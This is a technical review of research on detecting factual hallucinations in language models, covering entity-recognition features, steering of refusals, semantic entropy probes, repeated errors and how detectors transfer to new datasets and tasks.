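In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude declines to answer by default. Its researchers traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are similar to SAE latents. One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record" and is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known entities and known answers suppress it.

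When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the model's default refusal, so it declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for a known entity became active, the default weakened, and the model answered "Basketball". They then artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

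A familiar name can therefore cause a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

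In the Karpathy example, the model correctly recognised the name but wrongly treated its familiarity as a sign that the particular fact was available. An entity-recognition probe would make the same mistake and rate the answer as safe.

These are case studies of a few prompts. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had an interesting effect only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Anthropic's researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

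### Good detection without control

A direction that detects unfamiliar names well may not make a model refuse more often when researchers steer with it. Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for invented and real entities. This direction separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made Gemma 2 2B refuse less and fabricate more. They also amplified an SAE latent that was active for 88% of invented entities and none of the real ones, which had no effect on refusals even at 50 times its normal activation.

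They had more success with directions taken from the model's output vocabulary. One of these favours cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced the model's fabrication rate on questions about invented entities from about 70% to 40%. The same direction also separated real entities from invented ones almost perfectly.

Galeone and colleagues measured the cosine between detecting directions and a direction that promotes refusal. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.12 for the vocabulary-based detecting direction and −0.06 for the difference of averages, compared with about ±0.02 expected by chance. Although these values are small and steering failed, the researchers reject the cosine as a test of whether steering will work, because it was also close to chance for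 the format of the model's output, which they could steer easily.

They then rotated the vocabulary-based detecting direction by 15° towards the refusal direction. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for invented facts in plausible settings, with one wrong refusal among 55 real entities. They measured these increases against no steering, not against steering with the unrotated direction. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, so the rotation may have contributed little.

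A perfect detector may provide no control in one model, while in another a familiarity direction can turn refusal on or off. Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B at a single layer and raised refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered refusals for unknown entities from 73% to zero.

Even a strong steering effect doesn't show that a model normally uses a latent to decide whether to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two latents from *Do I Know This Entity?* in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced both the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong effect of steering with the unknown-entity latent. They then used only activations that occur on real prompts.

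In their main test, called installation, they pair a question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity. They copy the latent's value from the unknown case into the known one and measure how much of the normal difference in refusals this reproduces:

installation strength = (R_installed − R_known) / (R_unknown − R_known)

R is the share of questions that the model declines. Suppose it declines 10% of questions about known entities and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If installing the latent's value raises the first rate from 10% to 13%, the strength is 3/60, or 0.05. A strength of 1 would mean that the latent's value is enough to produce the full difference.

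Both latents reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. The unknown-entity latent increased refusals substantially only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range. They also asked the model about the same entity under its common name and under a rare alias. The model answered more accurately with the common name, but setting the known-entity latent to its common-name value in the alias prompt did not recover this advantage. A separate refusal direction did change behaviour at natural values, so the test can detect effects.

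These results weaken the claim that the latents are a main part of the mechanism that makes the model decline to answer. They don't make the latents less useful as detectors, because a detector only has to track unfamiliar names.

To test whether the problem was the use of single latents, Che and Li replaced them with a direction computed from the average hidden states of known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known entity the value from an unknown one reproduced much of the difference in refusals, but the reverse test had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the first test had little effect and the reverse test had more. A weak result in the reverse test can mean that other components carry the same information, so Llama may have more than one way to register that a name is unfamiliar.

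## Prediction studies: estimating semantic entropy from hidden states

A model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about it. Semantic entropy instead measures how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a journal version by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues followed in *Nature* in 2024. The reasoning is that a model that knows the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time, while one that doesn't may answer "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin".

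### Measuring disagreement in meaning

The calculation starts with several answers to the same question, usually ten, which the model generates with some randomness. A second language model then sorts them by meaning. It tests for entailment, which holds when the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another, and two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore go together. "He was born in Honolulu" and "He was born in Hawaii" go into separate groups, because someone born in Hawaii need not have been born in Honolulu. The semantic entropy is

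H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of group k and the sum runs over all groups. In the original version, p(k) adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers that fall into it.

Suppose ten answers form groups of six, three and one. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

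The semantic entropy of ten sampled answers ranges from 0, when all ten have the same meaning, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten have different meanings. Ten wrong answers with the same meaning still have an entropy of 0.

Ten samples give only a coarse measure of disagreement. The lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will still agree 35% of the time, giving an entropy of zero. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed to answer a question by five to ten.

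### Training a probe to predict the entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this extra computation by estimating the entropy from a single run of the model. They trained their probes in four steps.

1. The model answers each question once, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers store its hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. The model generates ten more answers with random sampling, and the researchers compute their semantic entropy using the simpler version of the formula.
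3. The researchers divide the entropies into high and low. They choose the threshold that minimises the squared distances between the entropies and the average of their own group.
4. They fit a linear probe that predicts the high or low label from the hidden state.

For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the best threshold lies between 0.3 and 1.6, where the squared distances from each group's mean add up to about 0.1. Moving 0.3 into the high group would raise the total to about 1.4.

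Kossen and colleagues use the probe's output, the probability of high entropy, as the estimated risk of an error. Training the probe doesn't require the correct answers to the questions, so any suitable set of questions would work.

The probes use hidden states from two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the finished answer, just before the end marker. The first position gives a warning before the answer begins, while the second also reflects what the model has written.

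The researchers trained probes on every layer, then combined five neighbouring layers for their main comparisons. In Llama-2 7B, the last five of the 32 layers were best for predicting entropy, while layers 18 to 22 were best for accuracy probes, which learn directly from answers marked right or wrong. In Phi-3 Mini, the accuracy probes used the later layers instead, so neither kind of information is in the same place across models. Hidden states also predicted entropy better than MLP outputs did, at least for Llama-2 7B on TriviaQA.

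### What the probe can predict before the answer begins

The study covers Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3 70B. The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The smaller models gave short answers, Llama-3 70B gave full sentences, and Llama-2 70B did both.

For short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The AUROC was only slightly lower when the probes read the hidden state before the answer began. Later layers usually gave better results for short answers, but for full sentences the best results more often came from the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers are used to predict the next word, which in a sentence may have little to do with the fact in question.

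Some of this success comes from the type of question. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for disagreement. The probes for Llama-2 7B scored very highly on it even in early layers, and the researchers think that recognising a yes-or-no question would be enough to produce such scores.

They also tested whether the probe follows the model's uncertainty by giving Llama-2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The probe was not trained on such prompts. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell as well. However, the estimates may have fallen partly because adding any passage changes the hidden state. They did not test this with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

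### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Predicting entropy helps detect errors only if entropy predicts errors. Kossen and colleagues therefore compared how well entropy probes and accuracy probes identify wrong answers. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two did about equally well, even though the entropy probes use no correctness labels. Across the models and answer lengths, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes to 0.020 against them.

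The entropy probes did better than the accuracy probes on new datasets. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The table gives the entropy probes' average lead, with the standard error.

| Model | Lead in AUROC on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama-2 70B, its two answer formats | 0.079 ± 0.030 and 0.022 ± 0.004 |
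| Llama-3 70B | 0.062 ± 0.019 |

Full sampling still did better than either kind of probe, as did two other methods that use ten extra answers. One is based on the average probability of the answers' tokens, and the other has the model judge whether a proposed answer is true after seeing its own sampled answers.

### Why entropy might be an easier target to transfer

An accuracy probe has to learn both how sure the model is and whether its answers tend to be right when it is sure. The second depends on the questions. If a model does well on geography and badly on sport, an accuracy probe can score well by recognising the topic, but this won't help it on medical questions. Kossen and colleagues suggest this as one reason accuracy probes transfer badly. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) later reported that an accuracy probe's score on hidden states fell from 0.87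 to 0.62 on new data.

Kossen and colleagues' other explanation is that entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. If a model learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, its hidden states might be much the same in both cases, but the labels used to train an accuracy probe would be opposite. In support, the researchers found that their probes predicted entropy better than accuracy probes predicted correctness.

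That comparison is only suggestive, because some questions, such as BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, have low entropy for reasons that are easy to detect. An entropy probe can learn such shortcuts too, and they could fail on a dataset with different kinds of questions. Even a perfect entropy probe would predict errors well on a new dataset only if entropy remained a good guide to errors there.

### Tests by other researchers

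Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested entropy probes on four newer models. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical questions into open ones. All probes read the last token of the prompt, so they made their estimates before the model answered. Each cell below gives the AUROC for full sampling, the entropy probe and an accuracy probe, in that order.

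| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 / 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 / 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.54 / 0.57 |

The entropy probe scored lower than full sampling in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by a negligible amount. It scored higher than the accuracy probe in only three, all on BioASQ. Each test set had about 150 questions, so many of the differences are within the margin of error. The entropy probe scored higher than the probability of the answer's own tokens, which takes almost no compute, in only seven of the 12 cases.

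Adding the entropy probe to the accuracy probe raised the score in nine of the 12 comparisons, but never by more than 0.04. So the entropy probe still predicts errors moderately well on newer models, and it captures a little information that an accuracy probe misses. However, Phillips and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so they didn't test the claim that entropy probes transfer better.

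In *ShED-HD*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) did test transfer, using one-sentence answers from Llama 3.2 1B. They scored detectors by macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms at a fixed threshold and averages the result over right and wrong answers.

| Detector | Test data | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy probe | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
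| Accuracy probe | Same dataset | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy probe | New dataset | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy probe | New dataset | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Full sampling | No training needed | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The accuracy probe did better than the entropy probe on every new dataset, which contradicts the result of Kossen and colleagues. The entropy probe's score dropped less when the probes were moved to BioASQ and TriviaQA, but it started lower.

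This result is weak evidence against the original finding. Vathul and colleagues tested one very small model, which answered only 33–42% of the questions correctly. Macro-F1 also depends on the threshold, so a probe can score badly on new data even if it still ranks the answers well. The result does raise doubt about whether entropy probes transfer better in a model of this size, and neither group has tested this on answers longer than a sentence.

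### Disagreement has no single cause in recall

An entropy probe predicts how much repeated answers would disagree from a hidden state at the end of the prompt or answer. Unlike the other three signals, it isn't tied to a particular step of recall, so a high estimate doesn't show which step failed.

Failed enrichment and failed extraction can both make answers disagree, but answers can also disagree when recall works. If a user asks for a film directed by Ang Lee, ten answers may name five different films, and the entropy will be high even though every answer is correct.

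This generality has the advantage that nobody has to mark the subject or constraints in the question. Kossen and colleagues speculate that their probes may detect a failure to gather the relevant facts, but leave any link to the recall mechanism for future research.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. This may often happen with associated hallucinations, such as the answer that Obama was born in Chicago.

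Repeated errors limit the AUROC of even a perfect entropy measurement. Suppose all of a model's right answers have zero entropy, and so do 40% of its wrong answers, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. The other 60% of wrong answers rank above every right answer, but the repeated errors tie with the right answers, so no threshold can separate them. The AUROC is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

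Phillips and colleagues found this problem in Qwen3 4B. Many of its TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy. The accuracy probe scored these answers differently, giving many of the wrong ones higher risks. Combining the probe with full sampling raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91.

The problem matters most when a system is allowed to answer only if it is very likely to be right. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy-based methods could not select a sizeable share of the answers while keeping the error rate at 15% or less. Adding the accuracy probe lowered the error rate among the answers that seemed most certain.

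Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect directly. They classed an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. They tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with the same number of errors and the same right answers in each test. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

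| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling for semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Accuracy probe on the hidden state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Accuracy probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The low scores for semantic entropy are almost entirely due to how the errors are defined. Because the errors are selected for having no disagreement, they can at best tie with right answers on semantic entropy, so its AUROC should be about 0.5 or lower. The result for accuracy probes is more informative because it shows that hidden states contain information that separates repeated errors from right answers.

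An entropy probe isn't trained to separate repeated errors from correct answers, because its training labels put both in the low-entropy class. Tan and colleagues didn't test entropy probes. They trained their accuracy probes specifically on repeated errors, which gave those probes an advantage. The accuracy probes also read the finished answer, so they could use its wording.

The probe in the last row of the table also uses the hidden states of another language model as it processes the question and answer. This helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

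In one test on answers by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Llama's hidden states alone scored 0.87, while a probe on Qwen's own scored 0.83. Llama's hidden states can't be used to see what went wrong inside Qwen, so the higher score probably comes from the larger model's greater knowledge.

The weakness is especially clear on questions based on common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), full sampling scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes. Wrong answers still had slightly higher entropy on average. The test may somewhat understate what sampling can do, because it used only five samples per question and a setting that makes them less varied.

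### How common consistent errors are

The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, varying errors became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues, repeated errors will make up more of the total, so semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors.

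Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested consistency by varying the prompt instead of repeating it, and found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as the medical benchmark Med-HALT. They concluded that hallucination detectors measure how consistent an answer is, not whether it is correct.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also varied the wording, along with the instructions and the amount of randomness in sampling. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They divided wrong answers into three categories:

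- semantic illusions, where the model answers correctly under at least one of the other conditions
- confabulations, where it is wrong under every condition and never expresses uncertainty
- expressed uncertainty, where it is never right but admits uncertainty at least once

With about ten rephrasings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, but hardly changed semantic illusions.

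A confabulation in this sense can have high semantic entropy, because the model may be wrong every time but name a different city each time. A semantic illusion can have zero entropy if the model repeats one wrong answer to the original wording and answers correctly only when the question is rephrased. The 36% figure therefore estimates how often errors persist when the question is rephrased, not how many errors semantic entropy would miss.

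Kim and colleagues also tested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven were detectors that used a measure of uncertainty, but none of the 14 used semantic entropy or its probes. The table shows the average share of errors that the seven detectors missed.

| Category | Missed without the "I don't know" instruction | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusions | 35.6% | 35.9% |
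| Confabulations | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at finding errors where the model could admit uncertainty. They missed half of the confabulations that remained after the new instruction, although these were only 4% of all errors. These figures are averages across methods that varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Miss rates also don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flags every answer would score perfectly.

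Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal values were best at detecting confabulations, and those that rely on the model's stated certainty were worst. The internal methods included SinkProbe, which uses attention sinks. An entropy probe also reads internal values, but it is trained to predict disagreement between answers, so this result doesn't show that it would detect confabulations equally well.

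## Transfer tests: new datasets, relations and tasks

Kossen and colleagues tested their entropy probes on question-answering datasets that were not used in training. A detector in use may also encounter other kinds of change, and working on new datasets is weak evidence that it will work under those.

### Five kinds of transfer

- **New entities under the same relation.** A probe learns from the birthplaces of some people and has to judge the birthplaces of others.
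- **New relations.** The same probe has to judge answers about spouses or employers.
- **New question-answering datasets.** Topic, wording, difficulty and answer format may all change together.
- **New tasks.** A probe that learned from trivia questions has to judge the summary of a document or the solution to a maths problem.
- **Text the model wrote itself.** A probe that learned from prepared true and false sentences has to judge the model's own answers.

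An ordinary random split tests only the first kind. The last kind matters less for the four signals, because most of their detectors learn from the model's own answers. The table shows what the studies of each signal have tested.

| Signal | New entities | New relations | New question-answering datasets | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to constraint tokens | Yes | Not in the study that introduced SAT Probe | Not in that study | Not in that study |
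| MLP strength at the subject | No test of the norm as a detector | No test | No test | No test |
| Entity recognition | Yes | Not separately | Not separately | KEEN, from short answers to biographies |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes | Not separately | Yes, with conflicting results | Only after training on the same tasks |

SAT Probe's shared predictor was trained on every relation. *Do I Know This Entity?* chose its recognition latents using all four entity types, which left no unseen type to test them on.

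A detector that reads only the subject's name gives the same risk for every question about that subject, so a new relation is an odd test for it. Its AUROC can still change, because familiarity with a film may predict errors about its director better than errors about its running time.

Most tests of the harder kinds of transfer use ordinary probes on full hidden states. A probe has many more ways to recognise a dataset from a full hidden state than from a single norm, so if it fails to transfer, that doesn't prove a narrower signal would fail too.

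### From prepared statements to a model's own answers

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of a statement as input and predicts whether the statement is true. They made most of their false statements by replacing the correct value in a true statement with a random wrong one, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The topics use different sentence templates, so this also tests it on new relations.

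Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results and then made the task more realistic in two steps. First, they chose plausible false statements, using the model's perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. They kept a false statement only if its perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one. They also dropped facts whose true version was not among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, because the model probably hadn't learned them.

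In the second step, they replaced prepared statements with the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. They asked each question ten times, had GPT-4o mini label the answers, and kept questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained the probe on questions from some quiz websites and tested it on questions from another.

The table gives accuracy at layer 16 for Llama 2 7B and layer 20 for OPT-6.7B. Guessing would score about 0.5. The first two rows are averages over the same five topics.

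| Test statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, new topic | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| More plausible false statements, new topic | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| The model's own answers, new quiz website | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The first row shows that a probe can work on new relations when the false statements are crude. Accuracy varied a lot by topic, from 0.92 on cities to 0.70 on chemical elements for Llama. The second row shows a moderate drop. Accuracy for Llama recovered only to 0.77 when the probe was also trained on the plausible statements. Some of these test sets are small. For example, Llama's set on animals has only 116 statements.

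In the third row, the probe was also trained on the model's own answers, so a failure to transfer from prepared text to generated text does not fully explain the result. Servedio and colleagues obtained similar results with datasets they built the same way from SQuAD and TruthfulQA.

The selection of questions helps to explain the low scores. Each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so neither the subject's fame nor the question's difficulty helps to tell them apart. A detector that reads only the prompt would give all ten answers the same risk, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Without these two shortcuts, which can inflate a detector's score on ordinary test sets, the probe loses most of its performance.

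It is also a harder test than ordinary use, since it leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. And the probe may have been reading the wrong token.

### Which tasks share an error signal

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance can depend heavily on which token it reads. On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct scored an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the reply, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the exact answer token, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the scores at the same positions were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.83.

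The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. In some groups of questions where Mistral showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. All 30 answers share a question, so the probe must have used information about the answers themselves. This suggests that Servedio and colleagues found near-chance accuracy partly because they read the last token. The result is less encouraging for detectors that must give a warning before the answer begins.

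Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, using two Mistral and two Llama models. The datasets included trivia, film roles, questions that combine several facts, pronoun puzzles, logical inference, maths and the sentiment of film reviews.

Most of the transferred probes scored above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a universal error signal. The researchers compared the probes with a simple baseline, the lowest raw score that the model had given to any token of its exact answer. The transferred probes rarely did better than this baseline, which requires no training and no access to hidden states.

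Two choices in the method favoured the probes. The researchers used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which a user with a new task wouldn't know. They also counted a reversed signal as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.4 scored 0.6. A user without labelled answers couldn't tell that the probe needed reversing.

There were two groups of exceptions. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among the tasks that depend on common sense or inference. Some results fit neither group, such as transfer from TriviaQA to maths but not the reverse.

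Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of one universal signal. A probe for factual hallucinations may therefore carry over from one set of recall questions to another. However, datasets that require the same skill also tend to have similar formats. The three recall datasets consist mostly of short questions whose answers are names, so the shared signal could depend on the format as well as the skill.

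### Transfer between recall datasets is uneven

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found less favourable results for question answering when it trained detectors for Qwen3 models on two datasets and tested them on a third. Neither an ordinary linear probe nor the paper's improved version transferred reliably. The paper suggests that differences in answer format and type of error caused this.

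Cavus and colleagues trained classifiers on individual MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and how well these transferred depended heavily on the training dataset. The BioASQ classifier was nearly perfect on its own dataset but poor on the others. The TriviaQA classifier did less well on its own dataset but scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. Both did better on NQ-Open than the classifier trained on it. A classifier's score on its own dataset was therefore a poor guide to how well it transferred.

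Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the same kind of classifier on more distant tasks. They used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets covering trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and vulnerable code. The average AUROC was 0.78 when training and test data came from the same dataset and 0.56 when they came from different ones.

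They interpret this as evidence that each domain of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons. But their datasets differ in task as well as domain. For example, misjudging the sentiment of a sentence about profits counts as a hallucination in the experiment, though it isn't a failure to recall a fact. A fairer test of domains would use the same kind of recall question for law, finance and science.

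The selected neurons also changed when Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the training on the same data with different random seeds. The average overlap between the selected sets was only 0.47, so selecting different neurons in each domain would not by itself show that the domains have different mechanisms.

### Detectors for answers based on a document

The strongest negative result comes from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied answers based on a supplied text and counted any claim the text didn't support as a hallucination. The results don't directly test recall from memory, but they show that a detector can easily learn the wrong thing.

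Their main dataset, RAGTruth, has three tasks: answering questions from short passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON data. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The researchers therefore built a naive classifier that flags every business description as hallucinated and nothing else.

The published scores imply that the test set had 150 examples of each task, with hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions and 103 of the other 300 texts. The naive classifier then catches 123 of 226 hallucinations and wrongly flags 27 of 224 sound texts. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no results, the AUROC is

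AUROC = (1 + share of errors caught − share of right answers flagged) / 2

which here is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.71. A semantic entropy probe also scored 0.71 on this dataset, and SAPLMA scored 0.70. ReDeEP, which combines attention to the supplied text with a measure of how much the MLPs change the predicted next word, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Within the business descriptions alone, its score fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

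The detectors could easily have used the same shortcut, because a linear probe on the last layer identified the business descriptions with an AUROC of 1.0.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested transfer to SQuAD, where the model answered questions with the relevant passage in the prompt. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-2 7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, questions only | SQuAD, after training on RAGTruth | SQuAD, after training on SQuAD |
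|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on SAE latents | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The last column shows that a linear probe trained on SQuAD could detect errors on SQuAD, so the information was present, but a probe trained on RAGTruth did not learn to use it. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was no better, with scores between 0.45 and 0.50 across all the RAGTruth tasks. ReDeEP doesn't train a classifier, but its settings have to suit the dataset. With Llama-3 8B, its score on another dataset, Dolly, fell from 0.62 to 0.50 when the researchers used the settings that suited RAGTruth.

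Some of these drops may look worse than they are because of how the researchers calculated the AUROC. In the Llama-2 transfer results, the linear probe's AUROC almost always matches its average recall, which is the mean of the share of hallucinated answers and the share of sound answers it classified correctly. This would happen if the researchers used yes-or-no predictions instead of risk scores. A probe that ranked the answers well but flagged nearly all of them would then score about 0.5. The SAE classifier flagged every answer in several tests and scored exactly 0.5. SAPLMA also flagged every answer on SQuAD but scored 0.55, which yes-or-no predictions could not produce. Its low score therefore does seem to reflect poor ranking.

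*Grounding Probes* (2026) contradicts the claim that such detectors never transfer. Its probes read the hidden states of a second model that processes the finished text. After training on RAGTruth alone, they scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering in another dataset, HaluEval. They scored 0.68–0.80 on HaluEval's dialogue and 0.64–0.70 on its summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue.

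On summarization, the probes scored 0.10–0.17 lower than on RAGTruth, even though the task had the same name in both datasets. Their success on question answering also isn't evidence about recall, because they read the internal signals of a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

### Popular falsehoods are a different task

TruthfulQA shows why some failures to transfer may not be due to flaws in the detector. Its questions test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the right answer is that they pass through your digestive system. A model that warns of some harm may have retrieved a claim that many texts in its training data make.

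In such a case, all four signals could look normal. The model may attend strongly to the watermelon seeds, show ordinary MLP activity, recognise the topic and give the same wrong answer every time. A detector of recall failures should miss this error, because retrieval has not failed. Poor transfer from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA would therefore be weak evidence against such a detector.

Conversely, a probe trained on TruthfulQA may learn to distinguish a common belief from its correction, perhaps because corrections are often phrased as denials. That would not help it detect that a model has named the wrong birthplace. In *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes did well on TruthfulQA while repeated sampling did only slightly better than chance, which is consistent with such a difference between the two kinds of error.

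Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tested detectors that combine information from many layers on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, a collection of fairly long texts with hidden false facts. The detectors reached an F1 score of up to 0.82 on HaluEval but did not generalise across the three benchmarks. Training on two benchmarks in succession sometimes reduced the drop in performance. Because the benchmarks contain such different errors, this result can't show whether a detector would transfer between two tests of recall.

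### Dataset features or different causes?

Detectors may transfer poorly because they learn features of a dataset, such as which kinds of question produce more errors there. The naive classifier on RAGTruth matches the scores of published detectors by using such a shortcut. The BioASQ classifier's poor transfer also fits this explanation.

The other explanation is that errors have different internal causes, each with its own signal. There is some evidence for this within a single dataset. Orgad and colleagues grouped TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved over 30 sampled answers and trained probes to recognise each group. The AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions with many different answers and 0.59–0.67 for questions with one persistent wrong answer. This fits the finding that repeated errors are harder to detect, but the groups are based on the model's behaviour and don't establish what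 caused the errors.

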